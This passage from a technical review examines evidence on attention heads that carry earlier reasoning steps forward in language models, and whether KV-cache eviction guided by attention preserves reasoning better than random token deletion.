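The results for the next item are the clearest evidence that reasoning depends on heads of this kind. They measure the task for which Shan and colleagues selected the heads, and random heads from the same layers had little effect on it. The final count is less specific evidence because one missed record makes it wrong.

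These heads attend to the prompt, however, while receiver heads attend to earlier reasoning. To test whether the final count depends on the prompt or the reasoning, Shan and colleagues kept the finished list in place and set the model's vectors to zero, either at the records in the prompt or throughout the trace. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma when they zeroed the records, but fell to 1% and 15% when they zeroed the trace. So once the list exists, the model takes the count from its own reasoning and no longer needs the original records.

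The model also uses earlier items to track its position in a list. Shan and colleagues copied the vectors from one item of an unnumbered list into the item before it, and the model usually skipped ahead as if it had already listed the later one. This happened in 24 of 30 trials with Qwen and 21 of 30 with Gemma, compared with 0 for Qwen and 2 for Gemma when they replaced an item's vectors with its own. These experiments show that later reasoning depends on information stored at earlier steps, but they don't identify the heads that retrieve it.

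### Heads that appear with reasoning training

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that a model begins to use when it learns to reason. They compared the circuits of a base model and a reasoning model, where a circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a behaviour. To estimate how much a connection matters, they fed a model two texts, took the difference in what the connection carries, and multiplied it by a gradient that estimates the effect on the output. Emergent heads are those in the reasoning model's circuit but not in the base model's.

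The two texts contrasted typical openings, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" from a reasoning model and "To determine the" from a base model. Some emergent heads may therefore help produce the style of a reasoning trace but contribute little to the reasoning itself.

Park and colleagues then set the outputs of 5 to 10 heads to zero in two R1-Distill-Qwen models. They compared the effect of zeroing emergent heads with that of zeroing heads found only in the base model's circuit, and heads from a circuit for trivia questions. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and the figures are percentages of problems solved.

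| Heads set to zero | 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 1.5B, AMC | 7B, AIME 2024 | 7B, AIME 2025 | 7B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 |
| Base-model heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

In the smaller model, removing emergent heads lowered all three scores. But AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the drop from 30.0 to 26.6 is a single problem. Removing base-model heads lowered the AMC score more than removing emergent heads did. In the larger model, removing emergent heads raised both AIME scores.

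Park and colleagues treat a change in performance as strong causal evidence that the emergent heads are a critical part of the reasoning circuit. By that standard, the trivia heads would be the most important reasoning heads in the 1.5B model, because it solved nothing without them. More likely, the model needs some of them to produce sensible text at all.

Weakening heads instead of removing them gave mixed results too. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model, Park and colleagues halved the output of heads that had emerged during reinforcement learning. The model's score on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3 to 3.3 (from four problems solved to one), while its score on MATH rose from 56 to 63. The heads seem to help with some problems and interfere with others.

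### Heads selected by what they pass on

Some researchers select heads by their output rather than by where the heads attend. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, gave 32 short word problems to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. An example in the prompt led the model to reason before answering in one run and to answer directly in the other.

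For every token of the reasoning, they copied one head's output into the direct run, at the point where the model was about to answer. They measured how far this moved the whole distribution of predictions towards that of the reasoning run, and how much of the model's preference for the right answer it restored:

margin recovery = (M patched − M direct) ÷ (M reasoning − M direct)

M is the right answer's score before the softmax minus the highest score of any other token. If M is 4 with reasoning, −1 without it and 0 after the copying, then copying restores 1 of the 5 points lost, a recovery of 0.2. Copying one head at a time had little effect, so Dura and colleagues sorted the reasoning tokens by part of speech, took the three most influential heads for each part of speech, and combined these heads into one set. They then set all of these heads to zero. Their controls were randomly chosen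 heads and heads selected by the same procedure but with random numbers in place of real activity.

| Heads set to zero | Accuracy with reasoning | Direct answers | Bare equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Selected by distribution | 0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Selected by margin | 6.3% | 9.4% | 9.4% |
| Selected with random numbers, by distribution | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Selected with random numbers, by margin | 28.1% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
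| Random heads | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Without the selected heads, the model could no longer reason, but it also could no longer complete bare equations such as 14 + 312, which involve no earlier reasoning to look back at. At least part of the collapse must therefore come from damage to arithmetic or something equally basic. Removing heads that the procedure selected with random numbers also did far more damage than removing randomly chosen heads. This suggests that the procedure favours heads the model generally depends on, whether or not they carry anything from the reasoning. Dura and colleagues accept that the set is not a pure reasoning circuit.

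*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) studies the content itself. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words a vector inside the model tends to make it write, now or later. For each layer, the method computes how a small change to a token's vector h would alter the final vectors at that position and later ones, then averages over positions and 1,000 prompts:

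J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying a vector by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words. While Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the output. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the vectors that combine a few directions, each corresponding to a word. When J-space content was suppressed, a model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. Because the heads keep running when this content is suppressed, the result doesn't show which heads had moved it.

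According to *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026), Gurnee and colleagues also report heads that relay J-space content from one position to another. Receiver heads would have to do something similar to make an earlier step available later. Mazaheri studied this kind of transport in Qwen3.6-27B, with tasks such as looking up a number that depends on the language of a passage. At the position where the model was about to answer, Mazaheri replaced one middle layer's attention output with the output from a passage in another language. By one measure, this moved the lens reading 85% as far as replacing the whole vector did. For the same passage, attention at that layer moved over 16 times as much language information when the task required it as when it did not.

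Mazaheri also found three components that shifted the lens reading by nearly the same amount but differed more than sevenfold in their effect on the answer. So finding a fact in the J-space is no better a guide to how much the answer depends on it than a large attention weight. The experiments did not trace which part of the passage the information came from. They also involved answers given without written reasoning, so they do not address relays between the steps of a long trace.

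### Zeros and averages

Setting a head's output to zero can exaggerate its importance. Suppose one entry of the output stays between 4.9 and 5.1 for any text, and later layers have adapted to a value near 5. Setting that entry to zero shifts it by about 5 and may disrupt those layers, while replacing it with its average shifts it by at most about 0.1. If accuracy collapses with zeros but not with averages, the model relied on the constant rather than on any information the head retrieved.

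This could affect receiver heads, because any that attend mostly to an attention sink may have a nearly constant output. Setting them to zero might then lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the sentences they attend to. The same applies to the heads that Park and colleagues and Dura and colleagues set to zero. Repeating their experiments with each head's output replaced by its average, instead of zero, would show how much of the damage came from the loss of information.

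### Heads that make up for one another

A small effect from removing a head can also mislead, because other heads may take over. Suppose two heads copy a result to a later step, and either is enough. Accuracy might be 60% with both heads or just one, and 20% with neither. Removing the heads one at a time would then suggest that neither matters.

Wu and colleagues found that retrieval heads partly compensate for one another. In one test, the sentence the model had to retrieve recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. With some retrieval heads switched off, the model's answer might include the sandwich but not the park, because the remaining, weaker heads still retrieved part of the sentence. With all the core heads switched off, the answer was an invented visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

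Similar backups could explain why losing 128 receiver heads had no significant effect. Even random heads tend to favour the same sentences, so many could serve as substitutes. Bogdan and colleagues could check by measuring whether the remaining heads attend more to the anchors once those 128 are removed, which would suggest compensation. If they don't, and accuracy still holds up, the anchors' content was probably already reaching later steps by other routes, or the model did not need it.

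Compensation also makes damage build up unevenly. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) removed heads from four models with about 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, starting with the heads that seemed least important for predicting the reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K held up at first, then dropped sharply, and had halved by the time 12% to 15% of the heads were removed. Near such a drop, removing a set of heads that matters only slightly more than the control set can reduce accuracy far more. The gap between receiver heads and control heads with 512 heads removed is therefore hard to interpret without results for other numbers of removed heads.

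### Lost answers and lost reasoning

An automatic checker marks a response wrong if the reasoning fails or if the model never states its answer in a form the checker can read. Suppose removing some heads lowers accuracy from 60% to 20%, and only 40% of responses still contain a readable answer. Half of the readable answers are correct, so most of the lost accuracy may come from the missing answers.

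Dura and colleagues found this kind of failure among others. Without the selected heads, their model sometimes failed to write the phrase that introduces the answer, or mixed the example into the problem it had to solve. Bogdan and colleagues partly guarded against this by repeating their comparison without the unfinished responses. Accuracy was then 29% without 512 receiver heads and 39% without 512 control heads, almost the same as before. This implies only about one response in twenty was unfinished, so unfinished responses don't explain the gap. The comparison doesn't show whether the finished responses still contained coherent reasoning.

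Mishra's study shows how easily one could mistake such damage for the discovery of a reasoning head. One way to rank heads is to measure how much each helps the model predict the final answer after it has seen the reasoning. But the reasoning usually states the answer, so the models predicted it with a probability of over 99.6%, which left almost nothing to measure. In the two R1-Distill models, a single head accounted for at least 96% of what remained.

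Removing that one head from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B lowered GSM8K accuracy from 60.4% to 2.6%. In the 7B model, accuracy fell from 68.8% to 1.4%. Removing any one of three random early-layer heads from the smaller model changed its accuracy by less than 5 points. In the 7B model, removing either of two random early heads had almost no effect, but removing a third lowered accuracy by 45.4 points, which weakens the evidence that reasoning depends on one head.

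Mishra draws no conclusion from these results because three random heads are too few to show what is normal, and the test didn't separate poor reasoning from broken output. That distinction mattered elsewhere in the study, where only 56% to 64% of responses from two 1.5-billion-parameter models had a readable answer after Mishra pruned heads by the answer-based ranking. When Mishra pruned the same number of heads by a ranking based on the reasoning tokens, over 97% did. Mishra recommends testing a single head against 10 to 20 random heads from each group of layers and reporting how many responses remain readable.

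Even a head that passes this test might not be specific to reasoning. Mishra tried to isolate such heads by subtracting each head's importance for other text from its importance for reasoning. The resulting ranking differed from the ordinary one no more than it differed between halves of the data, so the heads that mattered for reasoning were largely those that mattered in general. Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of removing receiver heads only on mathematics problems. If removing the same 512 heads also did about a third more damage than removing the controls when the model predicted ordinary prose, the gap would suggest that these heads are important in general rather than that they have a special role in looking back at earlier steps.

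## Whether keeping the most attended tokens preserves reasoning

Engineers often delete stored information about earlier tokens to save memory, and many methods keep the tokens that have received the most attention. Running these methods over thousands of traces tests whether past attention predicts which tokens later reasoning will depend on. If it does, the methods should preserve accuracy better than random deletion.

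### The KV cache

To write each new token, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. These don't change once computed, so the model stores them in a key-value (KV) cache instead of recomputing them. The cache grows with every token. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Efficient Long-Decoding Inference with Reasoning-Aware Attention Sparsity* that Llama 3.1 8B's cache for 128,000 tokens takes up 16 GB, as much as the model's parameters. A server also needs a separate cache for every text it is working on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LazyEviction*, put the total for 32 traces of 16,000 tokens at over 100 GB, more than even high-end GPUs can hold.

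KV cache eviction sets a budget, such as 1,024 tokens, and permanently deletes keys and values when the cache exceeds it. Tokens that attended to a deleted token before its deletion keep the information they took from it, but no head can attend to it again. Some other methods store the full cache and attend to only part of it at each step. This saves time but not memory, and a token wrongly skipped at one step can still be used at the next. Because eviction is permanent, it has to predict which tokens the model will need later.

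The simplest predictions use attention weights directly. The H2O method adds up the attention each token has received so far and keeps the tokens with the highest totals. SnapKV counts only attention from the most recent tokens.

### Tokens that fade and tokens that return

Hu and colleagues inspected the attention of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by hand on 100 MATH-500 problems. In 20% to 25% of the attention maps they found "milestone" tokens, which receive a lot of attention at first, then less and less, and never become important again. In one problem, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. Attention to the early steps fades once the model has written the result, (3, π/2), and the final answer attends only to that result. Hu and colleagues compare milestones to lemmas in a proof, which nobody needs to reread after proving the next one.

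About 1% to 2% of the maps contained "phoenix" tokens, which receive little attention for more than 128 steps and then matter again. These tokens are almost always in the prompt. Over 70% of the maps showed neither pattern, with attention mostly on the first few tokens and the latest ones.

Receiver-head scores can underrate milestones because they average attention over nearly all later sentences. Suppose 100 sentences follow an intermediate result. If the first 10 give it an average weight of 0.02 and the other 90 ignore it, its score is 0.002. A sentence that gets 0.003 from each of the 100 sentences after it scores higher, although its peak weight is much lower.

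RaaS, the method Hu and colleagues built on these observations, records when each token last received substantial attention and deletes the tokens that have gone longest without it, except those in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues object that a token that has gone without attention may soon receive it again. They measured the longest time each token went between attention weights above a threshold such as 0.0001, and found that it was more than one step for over 90% of tokens. That threshold is very low, since a head that spread its attention evenly over 8,000 tokens would give each one 0.000125.

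The length of the gaps is more informative. In a Qwen model whose traces ran to 8,000 tokens, 80% of tokens had a longest gap under 175 tokens, or about six sentences of the length that Bogdan and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues therefore rank tokens by

score = exp(−t/g) + 1/g

where t is the number of steps since the token last received attention and g is its longest gap so far. A token with a longest gap of 50 steps that was last active 25 steps ago scores about 0.63. One with a longest gap of 10 steps that has been inactive for 100 scores about 0.10, because it is long overdue.

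With half the usual cache, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 72.7% of GSM8K problems using this ranking, compared with 74.7% with the full cache, 62.2% with H2O and 39.9% with RaaS. All three methods use past attention, so how a method turns attention into a prediction matters. But the comparison doesn't include deleting tokens at random, so it can't show whether attention helped.

### Random deletion

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Random Attention*. Their method keeps the whole prompt. After every 64 new tokens, it gives each older token in the trace a separate random number for each head. Each head keeps the tokens with its highest numbers, up to its budget, so different heads keep different tokens.

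Wang and colleagues compared this with SnapKV and three more elaborate methods. R-KV scores tokens by recent attention and penalises those whose keys resemble other tokens' keys. VaSE keeps some tokens because the entries in their value vectors span a wide range, and picks the rest of the tokens it keeps at random, favouring those with recent attention. TriAttention predicts how much attention each token will get in future. Of the four, only TriAttention always keeps the prompt, so they also tested the other three with the prompt protected.

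The table gives percentage accuracy with a cache about a quarter as long as a typical trace. GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Tokens kept | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, MATH-500, prompt protected | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond | Phi-4-reasoning, GPQA-Diamond, prompt protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 93.9 | – | 70.7 | – |
| By SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 44.2 | 66.7 |
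| By R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 63.6 | 65.5 |
| By VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 66.4 |
| By TriAttention | – | 86.4 | – | 68.4 |
| Most recent | 24.6 | 84.3 | 32.3 | 65.8 |
| Random | 45.9 | 87.4 | 43.4 | 67.8 |

Protecting the prompt from deletion matters far more than how the other tokens are ranked. On MATH-500, random deletion scores 45.9% when the prompt isn't protected, well below SnapKV. Protecting the prompt raises random deletion to 87.4%, above SnapKV's 82.9% with the same protection. Keeping only the prompt and the latest tokens also does slightly better than prompt-protected SnapKV. Random deletion with the prompt protected still scores 6.5 points below the full cache, so the model needs some of the deleted tokens, but ranking by recent attention didn't identify them.

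One objection to relying on attention weights is that they don't reflect the values they multiply. VaSE takes those values into account, but it still did worse than random deletion on MATH-500. This is only a rough test of the correction that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed, because VaSE uses the range of a value vector's entries rather than the vector's length after weighting.

Wang and colleagues compared random deletion with the four methods on three models and five tasks, for a total of 60 comparisons. Random deletion was significantly better in 31 and significantly worse in one, where TriAttention led by 2.8 points on programming problems with Qwen3-32B. Prompts for these problems average 557 tokens, and the longest take up to half the budget, which leaves little room for the trace.

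Random deletion's 31 wins overstate the case against ranking because three of the four ranking methods did not protect the prompt. TriAttention, which did, scored within 3 points of random deletion in all 15 of its comparisons. The count also leaves out Qwen3-14B, where ranking methods won significantly three times, by 2.1 to 2.6 points. So choosing tokens with a good prediction of future attention seems to work about as well as choosing them at random, with small gains in some settings. The prediction also takes time to compute, and random deletion produced 32% to 43% more tokens per second than TriAttention on the same hardware.

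Random deletion still keeps most of the recent text, though, and only a small sample of older text. Tokens are drawn at random every 64 steps, and with a budget of 1,024, each token has about a 94% chance of being kept in each draw. About half of the tokens are left after ten draws, and fewer than 5% after fifty.

### Why attention loses the prompt

A model may work on a calculation for hundreds of tokens without attending to the question, then return to it for the next condition. Tokens that regain attention after such a gap are called phoenix tokens, and SnapKV will delete them during the gap. Wang and colleagues found that only 32% to 42% of the prompt's tokens survived in at least one head under SnapKV, compared with 55% to 91% under R-KV. Protecting the prompt from deletion therefore helped SnapKV more. It raised SnapKV's accuracy by 4.5 to 22.5 points in the four main settings, and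 R-KV's by at most 1.9.

The model can't recover a deleted question, because the question appears only once and nothing in the trace fully replaces it. Most of the failure of recent attention therefore comes from losing the question, which is a small, identifiable part of the text. The smaller remaining gap comes from the trace itself, where attention still did no better than chance.

### Copies in the text and across heads

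Wang and colleagues explain the success of random deletion by two kinds of redundancy. Reasoning traces repeat results that are still needed, so deleting one statement of a result often leaves another. Each head also stores its own keys and values for every token, so a token is lost only when every head has deleted it.

To test the second kind, Wang and colleagues inserted a made-up fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", into real traces and asked for the value 1,536 tokens later, without giving the model a chance to restate the fact in between. Groups of heads in Qwen3-4B share keys and values, so each layer has eight separate copies of each token. The researchers chose which of the eight kept the fact. The model gave the right value in 3% of trials with only the best copy, 1% with only the second best, 60% with both, 83% with three copies, and 99% with all eight.

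The combined effect is far larger than the sum of the separate effects, which is another reason not to judge a head by switching off only that head. It is also a reason not to treat one head's attention to a sentence as a measure of how much the model can get from that sentence.

But the copies in different heads don't explain the main result. When Wang and colleagues made every head keep the same random tokens, Qwen3-4B scored 87.1% on MATH-500, compared with 87.4% when each head drew its own. With half the budget, the scores were 78.8% and 78.9%. Repetition in the text was apparently enough to preserve accuracy. Keeping unbroken blocks of up to 64 tokens instead of scattered ones didn't lower accuracy either, so the model can tolerate losing whole sentences.

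Wang and colleagues did not check individual results in the traces to confirm that a restatement had replaced each deleted one. The model could also have worked out some deleted results again from the prompt. Its longer traces give this some support, since Qwen3-4B wrote about 7,100 tokens per MATH-500 problem with random deletion and 5,300 with the full cache. The extra text could include both new calculation and aimless repetition. Counting how often the model recalculates a result right after losing it would help separate the two.

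Neither kind of redundancy helps when a fact appears once and becomes relevant much later. Wang and colleagues asked a model for a passcode stated about 3,600 tokens earlier. The model reproduced it in 84% of trials with R-KV, 34% with VaSE, under 2% with TriAttention, under 1% with SnapKV and none with random deletion. TriAttention and SnapKV, which rely only on predicted or recent attention, therefore did almost as badly as random deletion. R-KV probably did well because it penalises tokens that resemble others, and the passcode was unlike the rest of the text.

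### Evidence in favour of attention

Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), in *Hold Onto That Thought*, reached the opposite conclusion. Across eight sets of questions, H2O and a version of SnapKV adapted for long outputs were clearly the best eviction methods for reasoning models. On GSM8K, R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 72% of problems using the adapted SnapKV with a 128-token cache, compared with 70% using the full cache. At the same 128-token size, it solved 37% with H2O and 6% with a method that keeps the first four tokens and the latest ones.

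That last method loses most of the question, so its 6% result isn't evidence that attention finds the important parts of the trace. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, keeping a window of recent tokens was one of the worst methods until the prompt was kept too, which made it one of the better ones. Liu and colleagues also stopped every response at 2,048 tokens. With the full cache, this model then solved only 46% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 62% to 70% in other tests with a longer limit. Many of the longer traces, where deleting tokens should do the most harm, never reached an answer under any method.

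Liu and colleagues' own counts cast doubt on their argument that attention works because it keeps critical words such as names and quantities. With the 128-token cache, SnapKV and R-KV both retained 68.1% of these words in R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but the model solved 72% of the problems with SnapKV and 5% with R-KV. Another method retained 67.0% of the words, and the model solved 6% of the problems with it.

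None of this explains why SnapKV did so well with such a small cache, and that result remains the best evidence for choosing tokens by recent attention. But implementation details can change the rankings. In *EPIKV*, Kolawole and Smith (2026) ran H2O on 100 problems with two ways of numbering the remaining tokens. H2O solved 72% of the problems when the tokens kept their original positions and 5% when they were renumbered to fill the gaps. Testing the adapted SnapKV and random deletion in the same program, both with the prompt protected, would show whether the two studies really disagree.

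### EpiKV and traces that never end

Kolawole and Smith wanted a ranking that didn't require reading the attention weights. Their method, EpiKV, first scores each token by how abruptly the model's vectors change when it writes that token:

change at layer l = length of [vector at token t − vector at token t − 1]

EpiKV compares each change with those at the last 64 tokens, so a general drift over the trace doesn't affect the score. In R1-Distill-Llama-8B, it then subtracts the result at layer 21 from the result at layer 10, because large changes at layer 10 tended to mark important tokens, while large changes at layer 21 tended to mark unimportant ones.

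Kolawole and Smith measured importance by overwriting 32 tokens of a trace at a time with filler and checking whether the answer changed. On MATH-500, the rank correlation with importance was 0.05 for the total attention that H2O uses and 0.14 for the change at layer 10. They conclude that attention is the weaker guide, but they put the standard error of such correlations at about 0.11, so the difference could easily be chance. Another attention-based measure, how evenly attention spreads, had a correlation of 0.18.

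EpiKV avoids the full set of attention weights but uses a small sample of current attention to choose which tokens to keep. Every 128 steps, it takes this sample by comparing the queries of the last eight tokens at one layer with the stored keys. It always keeps the prompt. The table shows results on 495 MATH-500 problems with a cache of 1,024 tokens. "Unfinished" responses reached the limit of 8,192 tokens.

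| Method | Llama-8B, accuracy | Llama-8B, unfinished | Llama-8B, wrong answer | Qwen-7B, accuracy | Qwen-7B, unfinished | Qwen-7B, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cache | 69.9% | 89 | 60 | 79.0% | 55 | 49 |
| EpiKV | 70.3% | 91 | 56 | 75.2% | 73 | 50 |
| EpiKV without recent queries | 63.2% | 122 | 60 | 70.7% | 93 | 52 |
| RaaS | 69.9% | 87 | 62 | 69.9% | 99 | 50 |
| H2O | 66.7% | 97 | 68 | 65.3% | 124 | 48 |

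Deletion hardly changed the number of wrong answers, and most of the lost accuracy came from responses that never ended. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. Without recent queries, it found the right answer, wrote "which is 2220" 279 times, and then repeated the digit 2 until it reached the limit. With recent queries, it checked the answer and stopped.

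This is some evidence that current attention shows which tokens the model will soon need. Kolawole and Smith never tested random deletion, so the apparent conflict with SnapKV's poor results against it may not be real. Their result shows that current attention is better than a score fixed when the model wrote the token, but both could be worse than random deletion. EpiKV also limits how many tokens it initially keeps from each stretch of 128, which spreads them over the trace much as random deletion does. Kolawole and Smith also had the models always choose the most probable token, which makes endless repetition more likely, whereas Wang and colleagues let the models sample. Adding random deletion to the table would show how much of EpiKV's success comes from attention.

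### The memory that attention weights take

Kolawole and Smith also measured how much memory it takes to read attention weights. Modern software such as FlashAttention computes a head's output in small pieces and never stores the complete set of weights. Returning the weights requires storing them all, and the memory this takes grows with the square of the text's length. A pass that returned them ran out of memory on an 80 GB GPU with a prompt of 8,192 tokens, while FlashAttention could handle 65,536. The extra memory is small when a model writes a single response, because each step adds weights for only one new token. It becomes a problem with long prompts or many simultaneous responses.

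The same problem applies to anyone who looks for receiver heads by passing a finished trace through the model. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B has 1,920 heads, so a trace of 4,208 tokens yields about 34 billion weights. Storing them at two bytes each would take 68 GB, on top of about 28 GB for the model. Averaging the weights into sentence pairs one layer at a time avoids storing them all at once. Measuring attention therefore still takes much less compute than resampling, but not with the software companies normally use to serve models.

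### Deleted tokens and used sentences

Past attention is a poor guide to which tokens a model can permanently do without, but the model may still use the sentences it attends to. Suppose a trace states an intermediate result in sentences 20 and 60, and sentence 70 takes it from sentence 60. If eviction deletes sentence 60, sentence 70 can take the result from sentence 20 instead, and the answer stays the same. Attention to sentence 60 in the original trace still correctly showed where the model got the result. The answer is overdetermined, as it is when a model can rewrite a deleted sentence, but here the trace already contains a second copy.

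A sentence can also affect the reasoning before eviction deletes it. For example, once the model has converted a number to decimal, deleting the keys and values of the sentence that decided on the conversion would do no harm, even though resampling would give that sentence high importance. Random deletion can therefore succeed even if thought anchors exist. Its success is evidence against the stronger claim that the answer depends on a few sentences remaining available until the end.

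Eviction also tests a different score from the one Bogdan and colleagues use. H2O and SnapKV use only the attention a token has received so far, while a receiver-head score includes attention from sentences the model has yet to write. A fairer test would compute the scores from a finished trace, return to an earlier point and delete the highest-scoring sentences from the cache before letting the model continue. The control would delete low-scoring sentences of the same type, length and age, and both runs would keep the prompt. A second test could also delete all restatements of the deleted sentences. If deleting the high-scoring sentences made a difference only in the second test, receiver heads would be attending to content that the model uses but usually has in more than one place.
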